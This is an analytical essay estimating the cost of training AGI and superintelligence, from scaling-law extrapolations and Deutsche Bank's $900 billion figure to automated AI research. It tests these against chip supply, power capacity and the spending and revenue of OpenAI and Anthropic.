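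The data might be harder to get than the chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, a sixth of what this model would need. High-quality public text may run out between 2026 and 2032, according to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a news item about a report by Deutsche Bank's research institute. Developers can use models to generate more text, but that also takes compute.

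Barak also estimated what such a system would cost to run. He estimated that simulating a person takes 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, allowing for silent thought and repeated attempts. That would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour for the smaller model and ten times as much for the larger. He thought a system that cost more than $1,000 an hour was unlikely to replace people at scale. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, his formula gives about $67 per million tokens. DeepSeek's own service cost $0.52 per million in 2025, about 130 times less, partly because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. The running cost, which Barak found "already tight" for the smaller model, has therefore become much less of an obstacle.

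### Extrapolating text prediction to $2 × 10^16

The most extreme price that anyone has derived from the behaviour of real models comes from an argument on LessWrong that treats a good enough predictor of text as an AGI. As a model trains on more compute, its prediction error falls towards a minimum that no model can beat, because text is partly unpredictable. In DeepMind's 2022 measurements, the part of the error above that minimum shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.153). The author of the LessWrong post calculated that this part would have to become 27 times smaller than GPT-4's, which takes

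27^(1 ÷ 0.153) ≈ 2 × 10^9

times as much compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, the AGI would cost $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of the world's output.

The small exponent makes this answer very sensitive to the target. If the error had to shrink only 10-fold, compute would have to increase about 3 million-fold, and if it had to shrink 5-fold, about 37,000-fold. Choosing a 5-fold reduction instead of a 27-fold one cuts the cost by a factor of 60,000, and no experiment has shown which level of text prediction corresponds to AGI.

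The author concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something else, such as better data or a better architecture. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. A commenter objected to using the price as a reason to expect AGI to take a century or more, since the cost of compute keeps falling. Nine orders of magnitude are a lot, but developers had been gaining one every few years even without spending more. The commenter therefore thought the argument counted against AGI within about eight years but was only weak evidence about the next 10 to 40.

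### What present budgets already buy

We can compare these estimates with existing systems. METR, which tests AI capabilities, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes an expert. Sina (新浪网) reports a figure of 16 hours for the leading models, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. Genewein and colleagues list other recent results, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and fixing nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

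An extrapolation from Grok 4 put the cost of the largest training run at $1.8–3.2 billion by the end of 2026. Developers therefore went from models that could do 4-minute tasks to models that could do 16-hour ones for a small fraction of Barak's $50 billion, and with far less than a billionfold increase in compute. Reinforcement learning explains some of this, because it improves a model's performance on tasks without necessarily making it better at predicting text.

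AGI may cost much more than the present models. Employers expect far more reliability than success half the time, as Barak pointed out. Genewein and colleagues also describe a fairly broad consensus that the current method is insufficient for human-level AGI. They name several missing abilities, including continual learning (gaining skills from experience after training ends) and dependable decision-making in changing environments. If AGI needs one of these, a larger run with the current method might not produce it at any price.

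### How better algorithms shrink the requirement

A compute requirement only holds for the algorithms of a particular year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, while a dollar of hardware buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. They multiply the lower algorithmic rate by the hardware rate and round down to estimate that the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold each year. On that trend, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

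Other measurements suggest somewhat slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report that the cost of reaching GPT-2's level of prediction fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose that AGI would take 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms, or $1.2 trillion. After four years of progress, and with no change in the price of hardware, the same system would cost

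- $31 billion if algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year,
- $15 billion at threefold a year,
- $930 million at sixfold a year.

The gap between the first and last figures is about as wide as the compute gap between Grok 4's run and Barak's smaller model, and it comes entirely from disagreement about one growth rate.

There are two reasons to apply this discount carefully. First, researchers measured these rates on levels of performance that models had already reached, where later developers know what works, whereas developers of the first AGI will have no predecessor to imitate. Second, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains depend on scale.

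The other problem is counting the savings from better algorithms but not the cost of finding them. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which make up a large part of the search multiplier. Anyone who applies the yearly discount with a multiplier of 1 is assuming that somebody else will pay for that research. This may be true for a developer that follows others, but not for a leader that wants AGI soon.

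### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

In an October 2026 estimate reported by 新浪网, Deutsche Bank's research institute assumes that training an AGI-level model takes 10^30 FLOP. Doing this in four months would take 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 GW of electricity, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion. Interfax's *В Deutsche Bank считают, что лучшие ИИ-модели к 2030 году будут "суперинтеллектом"* (2026) gives the same figures for chips, training time, power and cost. Both reports say the estimate is for AGI, although their headlines are about superintelligence.

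The bank's figures are consistent with normal chip utilization. Doing 10^30 FLOP in four months requires each chip to achieve about 12,000 trillion FLOP per second. R&D World's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin architecture at CES* (2026) gives the advertised training speed as 35,000 trillion, so the implied utilization is 35%. The advertised speed is for low-precision numbers, so a run at 16 bits would need many more chips.

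The $900 billion price also agrees with another estimate. At 72 chips per rack, 7.8 million chips fill about 108,000 racks. In *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, 許 reports that the broker Bernstein puts a rack at $9.1 million, above the commonly quoted $8 million. At those two prices, the racks would cost between $870 billion and $990 billion. Bernstein adds land, buildings, cooling and grid connections to reach $47 billion per gigawatt, or per 3,557 racks. The whole project would then cost about $1.4 trillion, so the $900 billion seems to leave out most of the construction.

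But this is a purchase price, and the run would use the chips for only four months. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, the hardware would lose about 10% of its value in that time, or $91 billion. Electricity at $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour would add $6–15 billion. In the bank's forecast for 2030, the computing and power hardware also costs far more than the run itself, at $200 billion compared with about $20 billion.

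The $91 billion estimate for 10^30 FLOP is about a thirteenth of the $1.2 trillion in the table of budgets. It is lower because it is based on newer chips, lower-precision arithmetic, and depreciation instead of rent. A forecaster who prices a future run on H100s can therefore be wrong by an order of magnitude.

The bank's estimated hardware cost falls from $900 billion to $200 billion by 2030, or about 1.5-fold a year, which matches the improvement in hardware alone. The bank therefore seems to keep the requirement at 10^30 FLOP and assume no improvement in algorithms. If algorithms also improved threefold a year for four years, the $20 billion run would cost about $250 million. The choice of 10^30 FLOP matters just as much, and neither news report explains it. Karnofsky used the same figure for a human-level AI.

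Interfax also mentions an AGI cluster with 6 GW of power and $300–500 billion of computing infrastructure, but doesn't explain how it relates to the larger one. The obvious possibility is that it is a smaller cluster with a later deadline. Running 26 GW for four months uses about as much electricity as running 6 GW for 17 months.

### Superintelligence by scaling up

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up compute, models and data; finding a new paradigm; combining many AGIs into a collective; and having AI systems improve AI. The routes differ in cost, and developers may follow them at the same time.

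Scaling up is the expensive route. Genewein and colleagues consider it the easiest to forecast, because there is a record of how compute has grown, but they leave open whether more scale would be enough. They point out that giving a brute-force search more compute fails on almost any realistic problem, and that better ways of searching have driven most breakthroughs.

Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the best-known price for this route, a trillion-dollar cluster. He projected that around 2030 a single training cluster would equal 100 million H100s and use 100 GW of power. In October 2024, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, predicted a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a person by 2035, and said it would take 200 million chips, 400 GW and $9 trillion.

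The last column converts the published prices into FLOP so they can be compared. It assumes an H100 performs 460 trillion FLOP per second. Son didn't specify which chips he meant, so the column shows results for both H100s and Vera Rubin chips, using the bank's implied speed for the latter.

| Who | Target | Hardware cost | Chips | FLOP in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deutsche Bank | AGI | $900 billion | 7.8 million Vera Rubin | 3 × 10^30 |
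| Aschenbrenner | Largest cluster of about 2030 | $1 trillion or more | Equal to 100 million H100s | 1.5 × 10^30 |
| Son | Superintelligence by 2035 | $9 trillion | 200 million, type not given | 3 × 10^30 to 8 × 10^31 |

Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars and the bank's $900 billion would buy similar amounts of compute. The bank's figure is for AGI. Aschenbrenner got his by extending the growth of AI spending, and although people often cite his trillion-dollar cluster in connection with superintelligence, he expects superintelligence to come mainly from automated research. Of the three figures, only Son's is a price for superintelligence itself. It can't be checked against a requirement, because he gave none and "10,000 times smarter" has no agreed measure.

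None of the coverage gives a Deutsche Bank price for superintelligence, and reports differ on whether the bank expects it at all. Interfax reports that the best models will be superintelligent by 2030, then adds that superintelligence may never appear. 聯合新聞網's *川普改稱超級智慧 德銀：真正的「超級智慧」或許永遠無法實現*, which relays a MarketWatch article, says the bank's basic view is that superintelligence is impossible because there are fundamental limits on how fast AI systems can go. It is therefore wrong to quote $900 billion as the bank's price for superintelligence, and doing so may also misrepresent the bank's forecast.

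Estimating the cost by this route requires guessing how much more compute superintelligence would need than AGI. This example assumes a factor of a thousand, which isn't based on any measurement. If AGI took 10^28 FLOP, the final training run for superintelligence would cost $12 trillion at the H100 price, or about $900 billion at the bank's price per FLOP.

### Superintelligence as a collective

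Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence could consist of millions of copies of one system. Developers might then need only enough hardware to run the copies, not a larger training run, and the earlier figures give a rough price for that hardware.

Under their definition with 30,000 experts, a collective needs the equivalent of 300,000 people to do the experts' ten years of work in one year. DeepSeek's service in 2025 cost $87,072 a day and ran about 93,000 sessions at once, equivalent to 195,000 people at Davidson's rate of 10 tokens per second per person. If an AGI were as cheap to run as DeepSeek-V3, the collective would cost about $49 million a year. If the AGI needed 100 times as much hardware per token, the collective would cost $4.9 billion a year, still less than Anthropic's compute bill for six months.

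This price covers a collective that matches the experts' hours of thought, but the definition requires it to outperform them. It is an open question whether extra copies would help enough. Groups of people benefit from working in parallel and from having different specialities, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical models can benefit from specialisation. Some problems also consist of steps that have to happen in order, and adding copies doesn't save time on those.

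Still, this weakens the assumption that superintelligence has to cost far more than AGI. On the collective definition, much of the cost could be in developing the first AGI, and the rest would be the cost of serving it. The serving cost wouldn't help estimate the cost of superintelligence if the definition requires a single mind with insights no group of people could have.

### A new paradigm

Of the four routes, a new paradigm is the hardest to price. Genewein and colleagues consider its effects nearly impossible to predict. Their examples include spiking neurons, analogue computing and training by reinforcement learning from the start, some of which might save a lot of data or energy.

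At the low end of the budget, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.2 million if somebody found a method as efficient as a child's brain. The high end depends on how large the trials have to be in the search for a new method. If small trials are informative, as they have been for most past improvements, a multiplier of 3 to 15 is reasonable. If researchers have to test every candidate near full size, the column for 1,000 applies, and it raises the total by more than any plausible fall in chip prices would lower it.

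### Better software on the same hardware

Superintelligence could be cheap if AI systems take over AI research and improve the software without waiting for new chips. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AGIs fitting a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into a year. An improvement of five orders of magnitude would reduce the compute needed to train a system from 10^30 FLOP to 10^25, and the final training run would cost $12 million.

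Whether this progress speeds up or dies out depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several papers on the question. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a number r for the times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

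2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and the table shows how long they would take. The last column gives the cost of that time at $11.9 billion a year, twice what Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

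| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | R&D compute used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 years | $212 billion |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months | $40 billion |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years 1 month | $25 billion |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1 year 1 month | $13 billion |

In a related Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give a 60% chance that such a feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

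The software route is appealing because, at the central value, a thousandfold gain in efficiency costs $25 billion, while a training run a thousand times larger than 10^28 FLOP costs $12 trillion. This comparison assumes that the developer already has AGI, that a thousandfold gain in efficiency is worth as much as a thousandfold increase in compute, and that r stays constant, although software must eventually approach some limit. Genewein and colleagues note that natural systems with this kind of growth usually meet obstacles and flatten into an S-shaped curve long before growth becomes infinite, and that nobody knows where those obstacles are for AI research.

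If 10^29 FLOP is enough to build superintelligence, as the LessWrong user thought, then building it would be fairly cheap. That much compute costs $121 billion at the table's price and $9 billion at the bank's price per FLOP.

AI 2027 also follows the software route. Its leading company has data centres that can train a model with 10^28 FLOP, and it reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, after AI systems take over its research. The final run is cheap compared with the trillion-dollar cluster. But the scenario's *Compute Forecast* gives the company 15–20% of the world's compute, which totals the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Renting 15 million H100s at $2 an hour each costs $263 billion a year. The company still needs all this hardware, mostly for uses other than the final run.

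### How far researchers can replace compute

The main objection to the software route is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A thousand times as many AI researchers would share the same chips, so their experiments might not go any faster. Deutsche Bank makes a similar point, according to 新浪网, listing the time experiments take, the need to check results and the speed of chip manufacturing as limits on AI systems that do their own research.

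If a developer with 140 researchers who each use 2,000 GPUs replaced them with 140,000 AI researchers, each would have two GPUs, which do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. That is enough to repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper 600 times, so each would have enough compute for small trials. But a trial at 10^25 FLOP would take the yearly share of more than 400 researchers. The company could run about 340 such trials a year if it did nothing else, the same number as before.

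How much the extra researchers help therefore depends on how well they can replace large experiments with thought and small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A common formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). At an elasticity of zero, the scarcer input sets the speed. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input makes up for the other.

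| Elasticity | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers on the same compute |
| --- | --- |
| Near 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.6 | 330 times |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got about 2.6 when they used each company's total research compute, and about zero when they measured compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model the company could run. The same data therefore support either the top row of the table or the bottom one, depending on whether research needs large experiments.

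Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements grow with scale, which points towards the second model. In the main reply, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest that researchers with less compute might have found better ideas for small models. We can't settle this from history, because compute never stopped growing.

AI researchers could also get around the shortage by designing experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones sooner and wasting less time on bugs. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, provided that the experiments don't have to grow along with the frontier. An elasticity near zero therefore seems too pessimistic to me for AI research as a whole, but these arguments are weakest for the final checks before a very large run, which are also the most expensive.

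The AI researchers also need chips to run. At DeepSeek's 51 sessions per GPU, 140,000 AI researchers would take about 2,700 GPUs, or 1% of the company's 280,000. If each needed 100 times as much hardware, they would take almost the whole fleet, leaving almost nothing for experiments.

The two estimates of the elasticity imply very different budgets. Suppose a developer that spends $11.9 billion a year on R&D compute wants research to go ten times faster. At an elasticity of 2.6, it could keep the same chips and use 25 times as many AI researchers. At an elasticity near zero, it would also need ten times the compute, which would cost $119 billion a year.

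## Checking a budget against revenue, chips and electricity

A research budget of $119 billion a year is more than twice the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend on all its compute in 2026. A forecaster can test a budget like this by comparing it with companies' revenue. They can also work out how many GPUs and how much power it would pay for, and compare those with the chips and data centres that companies have.

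### From dollars to gigawatts

Companies usually describe large data centres by their electrical power. One gigawatt (GW) would supply about 750,000 American homes, according to 聯合新聞網. Renting a gigawatt of AI computing for a year costs about $14 billion. Estimates based on OpenAI's bills, GPU rents and construction costs all come to roughly that figure.

OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's 2025 cloud bill at $16.3 billion. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged 1.13 GW, so each gigawatt cost $14.5 billion for the year. GPU rental prices give a similar figure. Epoch AI allows 2,090 watts for each GPU in a GB200 rack, including its share of the other computing equipment, so a gigawatt can run 478,000 of them. At the August 2025 price of $3.30 an hour, renting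 that many for a year would cost $13.8 billion. Construction costs provide another check. By Bernstein's estimate, a gigawatt of data centres costs $47 billion to build. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, the data centres lose $13.2 billion of their value in the first year, and electricity adds roughly $1 billion, for a total of about $14 billion.

The rents are from 2025. Epoch AI reports that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, so a buyer might now pay closer to $18 billion. At $14 billion, the conversion is

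gigawatts = budget ÷ ($14 billion × length of the run in years),

GPUs = gigawatts × 478,000,

construction cost = gigawatts × $47 billion.

Epoch AI counts one GB200 GPU as 2.53 H100s, based on advertised speed. Bernstein's construction figure is for the newer Vera Rubin chips, so the last row is only approximate.

| | $100 billion over a year | $100 billion over six months | $1 trillion over a year | $1 trillion over six months |
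| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power for computing equipment | 7.1 GW | 14 GW | 71 GW | 143 GW |
| GB200 GPUs | 3.4 million | 6.8 million | 34 million | 68 million |
| Equivalent in H100s | 8.6 million | 17 million | 86 million | 173 million |
| Cost of building the data centres | $340 billion | $670 billion | $3.4 trillion | $6.7 trillion |

On these chips, the budgets would pay for final runs of roughly 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP. As with the $4.1 billion run, a shorter deadline requires more hardware but doesn't raise the total rent.

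The data centres cost several times more than the run because they can serve customers or train other models for years after it ends. A $100 billion budget that covers construction pays for only 2.1 GW, slightly more than OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. A six-month run on all of that hardware would use about $15 billion of compute.

### The world's stock of chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Installing them takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers with the most compute used less than half of these.

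| Developer | H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | not given |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic start from their power capacity, although the figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are much rougher because both labs share chips with their parent companies. Meta, for example, uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see.

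A $100 billion run lasting a year would need more chips than all five developers had together. If it had to finish in six months, it would need more than were running in the world. A $1 trillion run lasting a year would need over four times as many chips as had ever been sold.

But the stock of chips tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring it to between 40 and 60 million. The year-long $100 billion run would then take 14–22% of the world's chips, similar to the 15–20% of operating chips that OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025. The $1 trillion run would still need more than the entire stock.

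At 186 GB per GPU, the year-long $1 trillion run needs 6.4 billion GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while 20 million H100s would have 1.6 billion GB. Memory makers would have to expand about as much as GPU makers, because a GB200 has about as much HBM per unit of speed as an H100. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports continuing bottlenecks in both advanced chips and power for data centres.

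### Finding the electricity

No known site could host either run by itself. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had a little over 600 MW of computing equipment in late 2025. The year-long $100 billion run would need about twelve campuses of that size. xAI plans to expand its Colossus 2 data centre to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, a sixth of what the same run would need.

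Several companies plan to have enough capacity for a 7 GW run, spread across many sites. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic has agreements for up to 5 GW from Amazon and another 5 GW from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Oracle expects to have more than 10 GW by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, including 7 GW of new capacity. OpenAI rents from Oracle, so adding these plans together would count some data centres twice. A 7 GW run looks possible around 2028 if a developer is willing to use most of its capacity for it, but a 71 GW run would need about seven times Oracle's planned total.

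The gigawatt figures in the table also exclude cooling and power conversion. Epoch AI assumes that a whole data centre draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment, so the 7.1 GW run would need 8–12 GW from the grid or its own generators. At $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the computing equipment alone would use $5–13 billion of electricity in a year. That is a modest part of a $100 billion budget, and getting a grid connection may be harder than paying for the electricity.

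Money alone doesn't guarantee that a data centre will be ready on time. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some developers are arranging their own supply. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, although Reuters could not verify this. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, and blamed other companies' late delivery of computing capacity.

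### How far training could grow by 2030

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI's earlier upper limit for the years before 2030, would cost about $160 billion on GB200s and need 11 GW for a year. It would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's run, so developers would reach that scale in 2029 if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

That growth rate may not last, because part of it comes from longer runs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's breakdown of the trend since 2018: each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips, trained for 1.5 times as long, and got chips that were 1.4 times as fast. If a run took four months in 2025 and the length kept growing at this rate, a run in 2030 would take two and a half years, and more than one generation of chips would pass before it finished. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about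 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth of the leading AI supercomputers. At that rate, developers would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2032.

In May 2026, Epoch AI looked at another limit, the share of the world's chips that leading developers don't yet use. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of chips has been growing threefold. OpenAI can keep outpacing the stock only while it can take chips from other users. If the top two developers start with 20% of the stock and keep growing this much faster than it does, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

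After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, since steady spending still adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

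### What companies plan to spend

Most of the money for data centres comes from a few large technology companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up how much they expect to spend in 2026 on buildings and equipment (capital spending). Amazon forecasts $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total, not all of which is for AI, is $720–740 billion, up from just over $640 billion in their January forecasts.

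Data-centre construction will probably speed up in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend another $278 billion, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Building enough data centres for the year-long $100 billion run would cost 29% of Bank of America's $1.16 trillion estimate. Building enough for the $1 trillion run would take about three years of spending at that level.

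OpenAI mostly rents its capacity, so its own forecasts are for compute bills. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes a reported increase to $750 billion in July. A presentation from the same month puts the total at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Bernstein added up the contracts that OpenAI has disclosed and got $614 billion, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Bernstein's figure assumes that every contract goes ahead on schedule, so the $242 billion gap between it and the presentation's total may be capacity that OpenAI wants but hasn't yet announced.

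The most relevant projection for a training budget is spending on research compute alone. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on it in 2028, according to Investor.bg's summary of a Wall Street Journal report on confidential documents that OpenAI gave investors. At $14 billion per gigawatt-year, that would rent 8.6 GW for the year. Anthropic's documents showed lower research spending but a similar upward trend.

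Anthropic has since disclosed its contracts in a filing of November 10, which lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the spending runs through 2045, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half is due by the end of 2030. Agreements without fixed amounts could add another $150–175 billion.

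### Why one run gets a small part of the money

Only part of each total goes to training. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and the companies with known figures used between a tenth and a quarter of their research compute on final runs. At those proportions, final runs would account for 5–12.5% of a compute bill, or $2.5–6.3 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026. That amount would cover all of OpenAI's final runs that year, and it is consistent with the extrapolation of $1.8–3.2 billion for the industry's largest single run.

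At the same proportions of research compute, OpenAI would have $12–30 billion for final runs in 2028. A $100 billion run would take 83% of that year's research budget and leave little for the experiments needed to design it. Over the period to 2030, $43–107 billion of the $856 billion would go to final runs, so OpenAI could afford a $100 billion run only if it spent almost nothing on any other model.

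At these proportions, a developer that spent $100 billion on one run would have a total compute bill of $800 billion to $2 trillion that year. For a $1 trillion run, the bill would be $8–20 trillion, or 7–17% of world output. A developer that expected the run to produce AGI might devote a larger share of its compute spending to it. If training runs made up 20% of the bill, as in AI 2027's forecast, the $100 billion run would require a $500 billion bill.

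If the cost of the largest run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, it will reach $100 billion between 2029 and 2031, and $1 trillion between 2031 and 2034. To reach $1 trillion by then, developers would have to keep up this growth well after Epoch AI expects them to run short of chips to take from other users.

### Whether revenue can pay for it

Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is the most reliable figure in the table because it comes from a regulatory filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at $17.0 billion for the third quarter. The forecasts for Anthropic come from Goldman Sachs, via the Financial Times and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). Goldman is the lead bank selling Anthropic's shares, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

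OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. Its 2026 figure is a company forecast that Bloomberg reported and Denar.mk repeated in *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. Its 2027 figure comes from unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The 2030 projection appears in BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030*, a short news summary.

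| Revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace | About $35 billion |
| 2027 | $136 billion | $105 billion |
| 2030 | More than $600 billion | $350 billion |

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at a summit in Berkeley that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He described recursive self-improvement as an increasingly important reason to invest, and compared it to steam engines building the next steam engine. He thinks it would be unwise to bet against it, but he also warned of an "AI air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the revenue never arrives.

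Recent accounts support his first point. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, though Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion. Borrowing is filling part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

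The case for the spending is that customers already pay far more than it costs to serve them. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Demand for rented computing is also growing quickly, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year. According to the documents described by Investor.bg, OpenAI would make a small operating profit in 2026 if it spent nothing on research compute. Serving current models can therefore be profitable, and the dispute is about whether it can also pay for training much larger ones.

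In the third quarter, Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Its total compute spending was nearly $10 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70. That ratio had improved earlier partly because demand grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had bought in advance, and much more capacity is coming.

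Even so, Anthropic wouldn't need unusually fast growth to cover its existing contracts. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, about a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, payments from October 2027 until then would average $117 billion a year. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and would have to rise by about another 70% to match those payments, and by more to cover salaries and partners' fees too.

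But the contracts leave little room for a bad year. Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70%, by value, of the infrastructure deals in its original filing. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei has said Anthropic could go bankrupt if its growth came a year later than expected, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Goldman expects Anthropic to spend $65.7 billion more cash than it brings in during 2027, and not to bring in more than it spends until 2030.

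Investors have to cover the difference until then. Anthropic's share sale and a private sale to business partners would bring it about $84.6 billion after fees. OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion of cash through 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). OpenAI had been seeking $30 billion or more of new funding but is now working on $20 billion, at a lower valuation. Some of Anthropic's investors, such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, are also its suppliers and get part of their money back when it buys computing from them. A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic and these investors at the same time.

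Revenue might cover a $100 billion run by 2030 if the forecasts are right and the developer spends an unusually large share of its compute on training. A $1 trillion run would cost more than the two companies' combined forecast revenue for 2030, about $950 billion. Investors would have to pay for much of it, expecting the resulting system to earn far more than any AI product does now, which is close to the bet Sekhon describes.
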